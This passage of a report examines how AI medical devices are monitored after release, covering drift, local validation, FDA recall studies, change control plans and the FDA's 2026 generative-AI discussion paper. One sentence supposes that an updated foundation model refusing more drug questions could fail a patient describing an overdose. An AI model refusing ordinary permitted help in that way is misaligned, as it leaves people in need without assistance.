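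Drift should prompt an investigation rather than automatic retraining, even though updates made after a detected shift did better than scheduled ones in the Toronto study. Automatic retraining can fit a model to a fault that someone ought to repair. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of eyesight tests on light boxes whose bulbs slowly dim, so the recorded measurements drift. The hospital should replace the bulbs, but a model retrained on measurements taken under the dim ones might then be wrong about everyone tested under the new ones.

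A sensible plan would combine these triggers, requiring a test for each new site, new version and major equipment change, a further test at least once a year, and an inquiry whenever a chart crosses its limit. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) proposes something similar for makers, with requirements ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on the device's classification.

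### Deciding what to do after an alarm

Rotalinti and colleagues recommend that clinicians and makers first check whether performance has really deteriorated, then look for changes in patients or measurements, and then review how people assign the labels. Following this order focuses the investigation on the most likely causes, though it doesn't prove what caused the problem.

When monitoring finds a problem after an update, the most informative next step is to run the old version on the same recent patients, which requires someone to have kept the old version and the recent inputs. If the old version does better, the update probably caused the problem and the maker should roll it back. If both do equally badly, something has changed at the hospital and a rollback would not help. The maker may then need to recalibrate or retrain the model, unless the hospital can repair the cause. If the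 new version still ranks patients well but flags too many of them, resetting the threshold may be enough. If neither version is safe, the hospital has to stop using the model until the maker fixes it, and the maker may have to withdraw it everywhere.

The right response depends on the speed of a change as well as its cause. For a sudden, large change in a diagnostic or triage system, Rotalinti and colleagues suggest temporarily suspending the system, investigating urgently or notifying the authorities. They think more monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough for a slow, small change in a screening tool.

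According to Rotalinti and colleagues, emerging regulatory guidance gives the maker the main responsibility for monitoring, while regulators check the maker's processes through audits and reporting duties instead of monitoring devices directly. But the maker usually lacks the patients' outcomes and the hospital usually lacks the old version of the model, so neither can carry out the comparison alone. They need to agree beforehand what each will supply.

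They also need to settle who can switch the model off. Marcus Schabacker, head of the American healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, raised this at a conference in November 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: overriding the model immediately, suspending it across a unit, and returning it to use. Schabacker also doubted that a doctor's brief glance at each X-ray offers much protection, because it doesn't show the hospital how often reviewers catch serious errors. A hospital that relies on such reviews for monitoring should audit them too.

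### The case for testing at every site

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues make the best-known argument for recurring local validation, their term for repeated tests at every site. They argue that people often judge whether a model is safe from one or a few outside datasets, which researchers tend to choose because they are available.

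Their argument is most convincing for models whose inputs include what staff do, such as which tests they order. They write that if a model that predicts readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible, since patients, care and data collection differ so much. The longer version of their paper cites a study of a mortality model at 179 American facilities, which found that differences between sites significantly affected performance.

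Local tests can also measure things that tests on an outside dataset can't. The same alert may prompt a bedside visit in one hospital and go unread in another, so its benefits and drawbacks depend on how staff respond. Youssef and colleagues list usefulness and fairness among the outcomes that only a local test can properly assess.

Youssef and colleagues borrow their method from machine-learning operations, the practice of running and maintaining models at scale, where continuous checks and retraining are routine. A hospital would first test the model on its past records, then run a silent trial. Youssef and colleagues think even a small amount of local data can help fine-tune the model. They cite a general model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to Covid-19 with data from the first weeks of the pandemic.

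Adapting a model may take less data than proving that the adapted model is safe, especially for a subgroup. Youssef and colleagues describe local validation as robust to changes over time and between places, but that claim is too strong for a clinic with 20 cases. They also offer no trial or other measurement of how many failures recurring local tests would catch.

Youssef and colleagues answer one objection, that a hospital without data could safely adopt a model tested on similar patients elsewhere. They reply that the hospital should still run a pilot because similarity is so hard to establish. This is a fair answer for a hospital that lacks past records but can collect new ones, though it doesn't help a hospital that will never have many cases.

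Such a hospital can still detect a large drop in sensitivity. Suppose the clinic with 20 confirmed cases decides to investigate if the model finds 14 or fewer of them. If true sensitivity is 90%, this will happen by chance about 1% of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 60%, the clinic has an 87% chance of noticing. Ten known strokes were enough for the Mayo Clinic to learn that a vendor's detector was failing there. But if the clinic's sensitivity has fallen only to 80%, it has a 20% chance of noticing, so it needs help from other hospitals to detect moderate drops.

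Staffing is the other constraint. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that rural, critical access and other safety-net hospitals may not have the people or resources for continuing measurement. (Critical access hospitals are small and mostly remote, with fewer than 25 beds.) The association wants vendors to be responsible for the tools they sell, which is in its interest because its members would otherwise pay. But its point about capacity is credible, and the survey evidence supports it.

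### How many hospitals test locally

The best figures come from an annual survey by the same association, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records. Those hospitals reported the following.

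| Type of evaluation | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

These numbers look fairly good and rose quickly, but "local" is a loose term here. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked about evaluation with data from the respondent's "hospital or health system". A rural hospital could therefore answer yes because its parent organisation had tested the model at a large city hospital, even though a local test should prevent one population from being substituted for another.

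The answers also come from one person at each hospital, typically the chief information officer, and only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for differences between hospitals that did and didn't respond, but weighting can't show whether a reported test was any good. The models include tools for billing and scheduling as well as patient care. The three categories don't separate a test after an update from ordinary monitoring, so the survey can't show how many hospitals check a new version before relying on it.

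Hospitals with fewer resources are less likely to test models locally. Chang and colleagues found lower rates of local evaluation at small, rural, independent and critical access hospitals, and *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes the same pattern for hospitals in deprived areas. Many of these hospitals don't use the models, so the lack of testing doesn't yet affect them. In 2024, only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in a larger system. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that belonging to a system raised the likelihood of adoption by 27 percentage points after allowing for other differences. As smaller hospitals adopt predictive AI, more models will run in places with little capacity to test them.

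Hospitals' use of AI is already spreading beyond the models in that survey. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. Of the hospitals that used it for images, 73% got none of those tools from their records vendor. Such a hospital may have to arrange data sharing and comparisons against old versions with several companies at once.

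### The FDA's request for comment

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It acknowledged that makers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. Its questions included what triggers a more intensive evaluation and how people define and respond to a loss of performance. The agency was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use. It stressed that the document was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

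The FDA received more than 100 comments by the December 1, 2025 deadline, and commenters disagreed about who should do the monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, asked the FDA to rely on its existing quality rules, arguing that prescriptive new requirements could harm safety and innovation. Hospitals and surgeons wanted monitoring but thought the makers should do it. Patients asked for openness, including notice when a maker updates a model that affects their care. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wanted evaluations to count extra visits, extra tests and distress, which accuracy figures leave out.

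Another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, suggested that locked models may need no monitoring after release because they don't change by themselves. This argument is weak because EuroSCORE, a fixed formula, still came to overpredict deaths after heart surgery. Most updates also replace one locked model with another, so the exemption would cover the new version from its first day of use.

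In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices in which it also asked for views on monitoring (FDA, 2026).

The most concrete result so far is a contract for ECRI to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in use, which ECRI (2026) announced on December 3. The method is meant to measure performance over time in the places where clinicians use the devices. When Schabacker described the work two weeks earlier, ECRI was looking for American hospitals to take part. It had also begun accepting reports of AI problems through its existing network for reporting device problems, and the first reports had begun to arrive. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. If only large hospitals with their own data teams volunteer, the method may require more cases and staff than a rural clinic has.

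## What recalls and public device records show

Until someone has a working method for measuring how AI devices perform in use, most public evidence of their failures comes from FDA records. The agency publishes recalls, adverse event reports and a summary of the evidence behind each clearance. If updates trained on data from a different patient population often harmed people, these records might contain some sign of it.

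### What counts as a recall

US regulations define a recall as a company's removal or correction of a marketed product that the FDA considers illegal and would take legal action against. Companies usually start recalls themselves, and the FDA seldom orders one. A correction can leave the device in use. Healthcare Brew, a trade news site, notes that "recall" covers everything from a quick software update to removal from the market. One maker's update may therefore be a recall, while another maker fixes a similar fault in a routine release that isn't called one.

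The company is also mainly responsible for finding the cause, as Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. It has to give a reason for the recall and investigate what went wrong. The FDA's database then lists the cause under a standard description, such as "software design" or "use error". The agency checks that the company's reasoning makes sense, and for the more serious recalls it considers an inspection. But a company that never breaks down its results by patient group is unlikely to discover that the problem was poor performance in one group.

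### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 search of the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices. The search found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events, and delayed or lost functions for another 44. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

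About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI. The comparison with other devices is weak because AI devices are newer. A device cleared in January 2024 had been on sale for less than a year when the search took place, so any recall of it had to be early. Recalls are probably still concentrated soon after clearance, since estimates that allow for the shorter follow-up put the chance of a first recall at 3.4% within one year and 8.2% within five.

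The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Those companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products quickly.

The US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew that it "is not able to confirm" these figures. The department didn't identify any error in its reported reply, and other researchers have found broadly similar numbers. Chen, Teng and colleagues counted 162 recalls among 878 AI devices authorised by March 2024. Ren, Zheng and colleagues found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices by the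 end of August 2024. Three months of new recalls are unlikely to explain the gap between 43 and 60 recalled devices, so the two teams probably matched recalls to devices differently.

All three teams started from the FDA's public list of AI devices. According to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, the agency compiled the list by searching authorisation summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and warns that it may be incomplete. The studies would therefore miss recalls of AI devices that are not on the list.

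### Whether clinical studies prevent recalls

Ren and colleagues measured how long each device stayed on the market before its first recall. They combined the FDA's records with notices from 18 European countries, in which makers tell users about corrective action. In the unadjusted data, makers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information about whether there was one.

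To separate the effects of different features, the researchers estimated a hazard ratio for each one. This compares the chance of recall at any given moment for devices with and without the feature. A ratio of 2 means twice the chance, and 1 means no difference. In their model, the probability that a maker has recalled a device by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/λ)^α × e^η]

Here λ and α describe how recalls build up over time, and η is the sum of the effects of the device's features. A feature with effect b has a hazard ratio of e^b.

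With 43 recalls and more than 30 candidate features, an ordinary analysis could easily find patterns due to chance. Ren and colleagues used a Bayesian method that assumes at the outset that only a few features matter much, and pulls weak results towards a ratio of 1. For each ratio, the method gives a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right. The last column below converts the ratios into the one-year risk for a device that would have a 5% risk without the feature.

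| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval | One-year risk of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information on clinical studies | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 | 7% (4% to 17%) |
| Reported problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 | 16% (5% to 42%) |
| Safety notice in Europe but no report in the US | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 | 20% (5% to 49%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 | 20% (9% to 42%) |

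Ren and colleagues treated a feature as raising the risk if there was at least an 80% probability that its ratio was above 1. This leaves up to a 20% chance that the feature makes no difference or lowers the risk. Their main conclusion, that missing information on clinical studies is associated with more recalls, depends on this threshold because the 95% interval runs from a modest reduction in risk to more than a threefold increase.

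The estimate for use-related problems is also compatible with no effect, though only just. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when people use a device in settings unlike the original ones, which could include using it on different patients. But the category also includes problems that arise when staff don't operate the software as the maker expected, so even a precise estimate would be weak evidence about the effect of a change in patients.

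The result for European safety notices is partly circular. Makers send these notices to announce corrective action, and the FDA may record the same action as a recall. The analysis also used reports and notices from the whole study period, so some may have come after the recall.

### Hardware, age and sales

The strongest result in the table is that makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. This has nothing to do with training data, since a scanner has cables, motors and moving parts that can fail whatever its AI does. Lee and colleagues counted 14 recalls for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical hazards, neither of which a program that only reads X-rays could cause. Their odds ratios adjust for clinical specialty but not for hardware. Because large listed companies make many of the scanners, hardware may explain part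 of the difference between public and private companies.

Sales could explain more of it. If each hospital using a faulty device has a 1% chance per year of noticing and reporting the fault, the chance of at least one report in a year is about 5% with five hospitals and over 99% with 500. Public companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units, which suggests their recalled products were much more widely used. Neither study adjusted for the number of units in use.

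A device's age matters because faults take time to appear. Lee and colleagues allowed for this only by separating devices cleared since 2020 from older ones. Ren and colleagues handled it better by measuring the time to recall.

Clinical testing may still be useful, but these studies count a device as validated even if it was tested on patients from one city and is used only elsewhere. Even a firm link between validation and fewer recalls would therefore not show whether it helps to test on patients like those the device is used on.

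*PROACTIVE-AI* used Lee and colleagues' dataset to train a model to predict recalls, and found that the number of patients in a device's clinical trials was the most influential feature. Because both analyses cover the same recalls, this result is not new evidence, although the paper presents it as agreement between two independent methods.

### What the cause codes record

Chen, Teng and colleagues compared the recorded causes of recalls for AI devices, for other software-related devices and for 510(k) devices in general. The table lists the most common causes for AI devices and every cause that involves a change.

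| Recorded cause | 510(k) devices other than AI (43,100 recalls) | Software-related devices (9,639 recalls) | AI devices (162 recalls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 7% | 32% | 42% |
| Still under investigation by the company | 9% | 6% | 23% |
| Device design | 14% | 15% | 8% |
| Process design | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Process control | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| A change to software, process, supplier or labelling | 5% | 5% | 7% |

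AI devices look much like other software here, but with more design faults and more unfinished investigations. The paper concludes that changes contribute substantially to AI recalls, but the evidence is weak. The 7% is 11 recalls, and a rate of 5% would have produced about eight. Chance could easily explain the difference, especially since one device can have several recalls.

Seven of the 162 recalls, or 4%, have a cause that refers to a software change. This is the closest available estimate of how many recalls followed an update, but it could be too high or too low. Some of the seven changes may have been to a menu or a file format rather than to the model. The count may also miss some recalls, because a company might choose "software design" for a fault that an earlier update introduced, and 37 recalls are still under investigation. If all 37 involved software changes, the share would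 rise to 27%. The cause codes don't show which version was running or when the maker last retrained the model.

None of the 42 causes in the data refers to a mismatch between the patients in the training data and those on whom doctors used the device. A company that found such a mismatch would have to choose a broader cause, such as "software design" or "labeling design". "Software in the use environment" sounds closer, but no AI recall in the study has that code. The lack of recalls attributed to population mismatch is therefore weak evidence that mismatches are rare. Chen, Teng and colleagues acknowledge that public recall databases also lack comprehensive information on how performance drifts in use.

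### Three recalls in the FDA's database

Individual entries can be more informative than the codes. In one recall of an AI product, the stated problem was low sensitivity, which could delay diagnosis and treatment. Poor accuracy alone can therefore lead to a recall. But low sensitivity can have several causes. The model may have been weak from the start, a retrained version may have lost accuracy, or the product may have been used on patients unlike those in its training data. An investigator would need results for each version and each group of patients to tell these causes apart.

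A second recall involved software that could show another patient's images when a doctor compared scans. This fault could cause serious harm, but it is unrelated to where the training data came from. A test on local patients might happen to reveal such a fault, but ordinary software testing should be designed to find it.

In the third case, lubricating grease could leave visible dots or lines on images of the head. The machine is on the FDA's list because it includes AI, but the AI had nothing to do with the recall. The same fault is recorded for two devices. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a fault like this can count as two events.

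### When a loss goes unreported

A recall usually begins when someone notices a fault, but a loss of accuracy in one group of patients is hard to notice. The update discussed earlier raised missed cases in one subgroup from 20 to 40 but cut the total from 200 to 148 per 1,000 patients with the disease. If doctors report one in every 50 missed cases to the maker, complaints fall from about four to about three.

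Each of those reports would also look unremarkable. Nobody expects the model to find every case, so a single miss doesn't prove there is a defect. Researchers found the losses at hospitals by comparing predictions with outcomes for large numbers of patients, which a doctor reporting one case can't do.

The legal definition is another obstacle, because a recall involves a product that the FDA considers to violate the law. A maker whose update met every criterion in its authorised plan could argue that it had followed the rules, especially if the plan set no separate threshold for the subgroup. The maker could still decide that the update endangered those patients and withdraw it, or the FDA could press it to do so, but someone would first have to calculate the sensitivity for that subgroup.

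Adverse-event reports give an incomplete record of AI device failures. A November 2024 search of the FDA's database found 489 reports about 36 of the 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. Of these, 458 described malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death. A missed diagnosis is less likely to be reported, because the software appears to be working normally and the doctor may not learn of the disease until months later.

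Ren and colleagues' data also suggest that problem reports are a poor warning of recalls. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found neither an adverse-event report in the US nor a safety notice in Europe.

Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote Lee and colleagues' study, has suggested a check that doesn't depend on complaints. According to MedTech Dive, Dai proposed that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the device has no public clinical data, no validation after release and no proof that it works in practice. This would force makers to collect evidence, but a maker that updates its software quarterly would release 20 versions before the deadline. Good results for the current version would be weak evidence that the earlier ones had worked for the patients who relied on them.

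### What public files say about patients

A hospital that wants to know whether a device suits its patients can start with the FDA's public summary of the evidence. For the 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023, only 18% of the summaries gave the number of study sites, and the median among those was four. Just 4.5% described the patients' demographic characteristics, and 8.7% gave results for separate groups. Summaries for 17 devices gave results by race or ethnicity.

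Newer summaries are more complete. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined all 168 AI devices it identified as authorised in 2024. Their summaries reported patients' sex for 43.5% of devices and race or ethnicity for 15.5%, whereas an earlier review of devices authorised up to 2023 had found race or ethnicity for only 3.6%. The 2024 devices' summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity for 29%, although some devices, such as those that measure organ size, need other measures.

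Results for each patient group are more useful than a description of the patients. If a summary reports that 12% of the test patients were Black, a hospital learns that the maker included Black patients, but not whether the model worked for them. The maker may have calculated results for each group and left them out of the public summary, which contains only part of what the FDA receives. The hospital could ask the maker for these results before signing a contract.

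Even the files on recalled devices contain little about subgroups. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, assembled the set of 903 devices that Ren and colleagues later used. Windecker's team found reported clinical performance studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices. One of those studies gave information by sex and two by age. Outside researchers therefore can't use these files to check whether recalled devices performed badly in particular groups before release.

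There is even less information about patients' health after doctors use AI. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of 1,357 devices had been evaluated for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

### How many devices have an authorised plan

Most AI devices don't have an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) has the count over the longest period, but other researchers have found higher rates.

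| Devices authorised in | AI devices examined | With a PCCP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 794 | 43 (5.4%) |
| 2024 | 168 | 28 (16.7%) |
| April to June 2026 | 86 | 12 (14.0%) |

The 2024 figure comes from the study of that year's 168 devices. The latest figure comes from *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a report by the consultancy Innolitics. The software vendor IntuitionLabs puts the 2025 share at 10.2%.

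These counts can't all be right. If 28 devices authorised in 2024 had plans, Dabek and colleagues' total leaves only 15 for 2023 and 2025 combined. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which reviewed records up to April 2026, found 22 in 2025 in radiology alone.

The FDA's records may be part of the reason. For nine of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the reviewers had to resolve by hand discrepancies between the agency's database and its summaries. A researcher who relied on the database alone could miss some plans. If the FDA corrected the database, a hospital could find out whether its device is allowed to change without another review. For now, a reasonable estimate is that between one in ten and one in six new AI devices has a plan, and the share among all devices in use is much lower.

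Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a missed opportunity and think makers face unidentified barriers. Makers may often find it easier to file again. They can use a Special 510(k), a shorter route for some changes to a maker's own device. Innolitics found 12 of these among the authorisations from April to June 2026, with a median review time of 29 days, compared with 170.5 days for an ordinary 510(k). A company that retrains once a year might rather wait a month than write a plan for changes it can't yet describe.

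Some of those 12 changes were of the kind that matters when patients differ from the training population. Lunit changed its mammography model and the outputs it gives doctors. Imeka extended its brain-scan software to adolescents. The FDA authorised both changes before the new versions went on sale. It wouldn't do that for an update under a PCCP. But a short review protects adolescents only if the maker submits evidence from enough of them.

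Recall studies can't settle whether plans make updates safer or riskier. Most plans are recent, with nearly two-thirds of those in the radiology review dating from 2025, and the recall data described here end in 2024. Even newer data would include few recalls of devices with plans. If makers recalled 5% of devices, with or without plans, they would recall about two of 43 devices with plans.

### What the plans cover

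In the radiology review, the most common planned changes included retraining on new data, making devices compatible with more equipment and improving the algorithm. Many authorised plans therefore allow updates that can introduce patterns from another population.

The reviewers scored the public description of each of these plans from 0 to 8 for how fully it covered the planned changes, the data and tests, evaluation in practice, and monitoring after release. Scores spanned the whole range and averaged 5. The public summaries contained no predefined drift threshold that would prompt retraining. A low score is a sign of poor public disclosure, but the plan itself may still be good, because the maker may have given the FDA more detail in private.

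Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements that the FDA recommends reporting. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the list of changes appeared for 90% of plans, the protocol for 83%, the arrangements for telling users for 74% and the impact assessment for 72%. All four appeared for 72%. These figures measure whether an element was present but not how good it was. A summary that promised to retrain on "additional data" could count as listing a change without identifying the hospitals or countries that would supply the data.

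An update under a plan needs no new submission and so produces no new public summary, which makes how the maker tells users especially important. Of the plans that described notification, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% messages in the software, 30% direct correspondence and 18% release notes. More than half used at least two methods. A hospital whose supplier only revises the instructions might not realise the model has changed, and would then have no reason to compare the versions.

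At least one paper describes in detail an update released under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* covers a new version of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The plan required the new version to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and test data. Before release, the maker also had to compare the two versions' performance in subgroups and confirm that the new version performed no worse.

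That last condition provides a protection that a plan with only an overall threshold lacks. How well it works depends on the margin and the number of test patients in each subgroup, and some subgroups are likely to be small because idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is rare. The FDA could ask makers to publish both numbers for every subgroup a plan names, so that hospitals could judge how large a loss in performance the test could have missed among patients like theirs.

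## Who should check an update: the dispute over generative AI devices

The maker of Fibresolve knew when there was a new version to test because it had built that version itself. Makers of devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text or images, may not know. Many companies build their products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and runs. When that company changes its model, the medical device changes too, even though the device's maker has retrained nothing.

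The FDA asked for views on this problem on August 18, 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out its ideas. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case, authorising the first predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as early as 2020.

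There is almost no record so far of how updates to generative AI devices turn out. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any such device. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that uses a large language model under clinicians' supervision. The two accounts may be compatible, since UpDoc's product converses freely but follows a fixed medical protocol.

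### A device that changes without its maker

Suppose a company sells a chat tool for advising patients with new symptoms on whether to go to the emergency department. The tool runs on another company's foundation model. The tool's maker wrote the model's instructions, chose the medical guidelines it uses and tested the result. Then the model's developer switches to a new version.

According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA identifies three ways a generative device can change. The maker may update or retrain it, the model may keep evolving, or an outside developer may update the foundation model. The FDA recommends that makers report in a PCCP how similar the training data are to the intended patients, but in the last case the maker may not know whose data the developer added and so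 can't report this. Even the developer may be unable to describe the source population, because text collected from the internet doesn't include a record of patients' ages and illnesses.

A change to an outside model can matter even if it has nothing to do with medicine. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that an outside model can affect what a device refuses to discuss and how it formats its answers. If a new version of the model refuses more questions about drugs, a chat tool that uses it might fail a patient who describes an overdose.

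The FDA would evaluate the finished device as patients use it, rather than the foundation model alone. The device's maker therefore remains responsible when the model's developer changes the model. The agency asks how makers could detect and assess such changes, and suggests contracts and technical controls. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate advance notice and "version pinning", which keeps the device on one fixed version of the model. Pinning comes close to locking the model, and lets the maker test a new version before any patient uses it. But a small device company may have little bargaining power with a large developer. If the developer withdraws the pinned version, the maker has to switch or stop selling the device, even if the new version hasn't passed the maker's tests.

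For changes after release, the FDA is considering requirements that range from a note in the maker's own records to authorisation before the change takes effect. The strictest option depends on pinning, because without it a change could take effect before the maker has sought authorisation.

### Repeating the original tests

The FDA's proposed method is based on how medicine assesses doctors. Before release, the maker would run the finished device through a large set of test cases, called a benchmark, and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example through a silent trial, which the FDA calls "shadow deployment". After a change, the maker would rerun the benchmark and compare the scores.

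Repeating a benchmark is fast, puts no patients at risk and gives both versions the same cases. In 2024, the Innolitics article suggested to the FDA that makers repeat a test every night to catch changes that a model's developer hadn't announced.

Generative models can answer the same question differently each time, so their benchmark scores can vary even if nobody changes anything. Suppose the chat tool's benchmark has 1,000 cases, and the tool always gets 800 right and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. Its average score is 90%, but the nightly score will vary with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25) / 1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. If the maker set limits three standard deviations above and below the average, it would get a false alarm about once a year, but would take two and a half weeks on average to notice a drop of one percentage point. If it ran every case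 ten times a night and averaged the results, it would usually notice the drop on the first night.

An update can perform well on average and still do worse for one group. The FDA's proposed benchmark therefore includes a subgroup test, which covers dialects, accents and literacy as well as demographic groups. Language differences matter for a chat tool because a new version might be just as accurate on medical facts but worse at interpreting how some patients describe their symptoms. The maker could write messages describing 200 emergencies in standard English, rewrite each in a dialect, and compare the tool's answers. That is much easier than finding 200 patients with a rare disease. But invented messages may not resemble what a frightened patient types, so the maker would still need to check the tool on real ones.

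Public benchmarks have other weaknesses, some of which the FDA lists. One is contamination, in which test cases end up in a model's training data and the model scores well because it was trained on the answers. A device maker that doesn't know what data the model's developer trained it on can't rule this out. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain test data. Keeping those data private would make contamination less likely, but it wouldn't make the cases representative of any particular clinic's patients.

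Grading thousands of written answers is expensive. According to Innolitics, the FDA would allow another language model to do it, if that model is independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. But the grader can change too. If the chat tool's score drops by three points, the tool may have become worse or the grader stricter. The maker could tell which by having the grader re-mark old answers that clinicians have already graded.

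### A confidential file on the model

The FDA also suggests a Foundation Model Device Master File, through which a model's developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information. Device makers could cite the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The file might describe where the training data came from, known failures in healthcare, results for subgroups, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive the FDA has a similar arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule can disclose its ingredients to the agency while keeping them secret from the drug company.

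This is the only proposal in the paper that directly addresses whose data went into an outside update. However, the information would go to the FDA, while the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. If a maker could document an outside change only in its own records, an FDA reviewer would have no application to prompt them to read the file. The file would also become misleading unless the developer revised it with every new version.

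Developers may not file, and the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer win medical customers. That may be true of a developer that sells mainly to healthcare companies, but a general-purpose developer with customers in many industries has less reason to file.

### Less evidence before release, more after it

The paper's most contested idea, which the FDA is considering, is to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for more monitoring afterward. The maker might repeat the benchmark periodically, watch for drift, and have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations.

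Innolitics makes the fullest case for requiring less study before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch. If the foundation model changes several times a year, much of that evidence may be out of date by the time patients use the device. Monitoring covers the versions patients use and can reveal failures nobody thought to test for. It also spreads the cost over the years when the product earns money, whereas a large study before release can bankrupt a small company.

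The Innolitics author lobbied for this trade at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, and the firm sells help with clearance, so it has a financial interest in the outcome. The point about outdated evidence is still sound, and researchers with no device to sell have made it about ordinary prediction models. A weaker part of the argument is that any serious maker would monitor its device anyway. If so, the FDA would be giving up evidence in exchange for monitoring that would happen without the trade. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, doubts that makers can be counted on. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but "that's not always happening".

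The main argument against the trade is that patients are exposed to the device's errors while the maker gathers evidence. Suppose 2% of the chat tool's conversations involve an emergency, and a change raises the share of emergencies it misses from 5% to 15%. If reviewers investigate when the tool misses at least six of 50 emergencies, they have a 78% chance of noticing the change, and a 4% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. They have to read about 2,500 conversations to find 50 emergencies.

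| How reviewers get 2,500 conversations | Total conversations in that time | Extra emergencies missed by patients' advice tool |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment, with answers hidden from patients | 2,500 | 0 |
| After release, reading one in 10 | 25,000 | 50 |
| After release, reading one in 100 | 250,000 | 500 |

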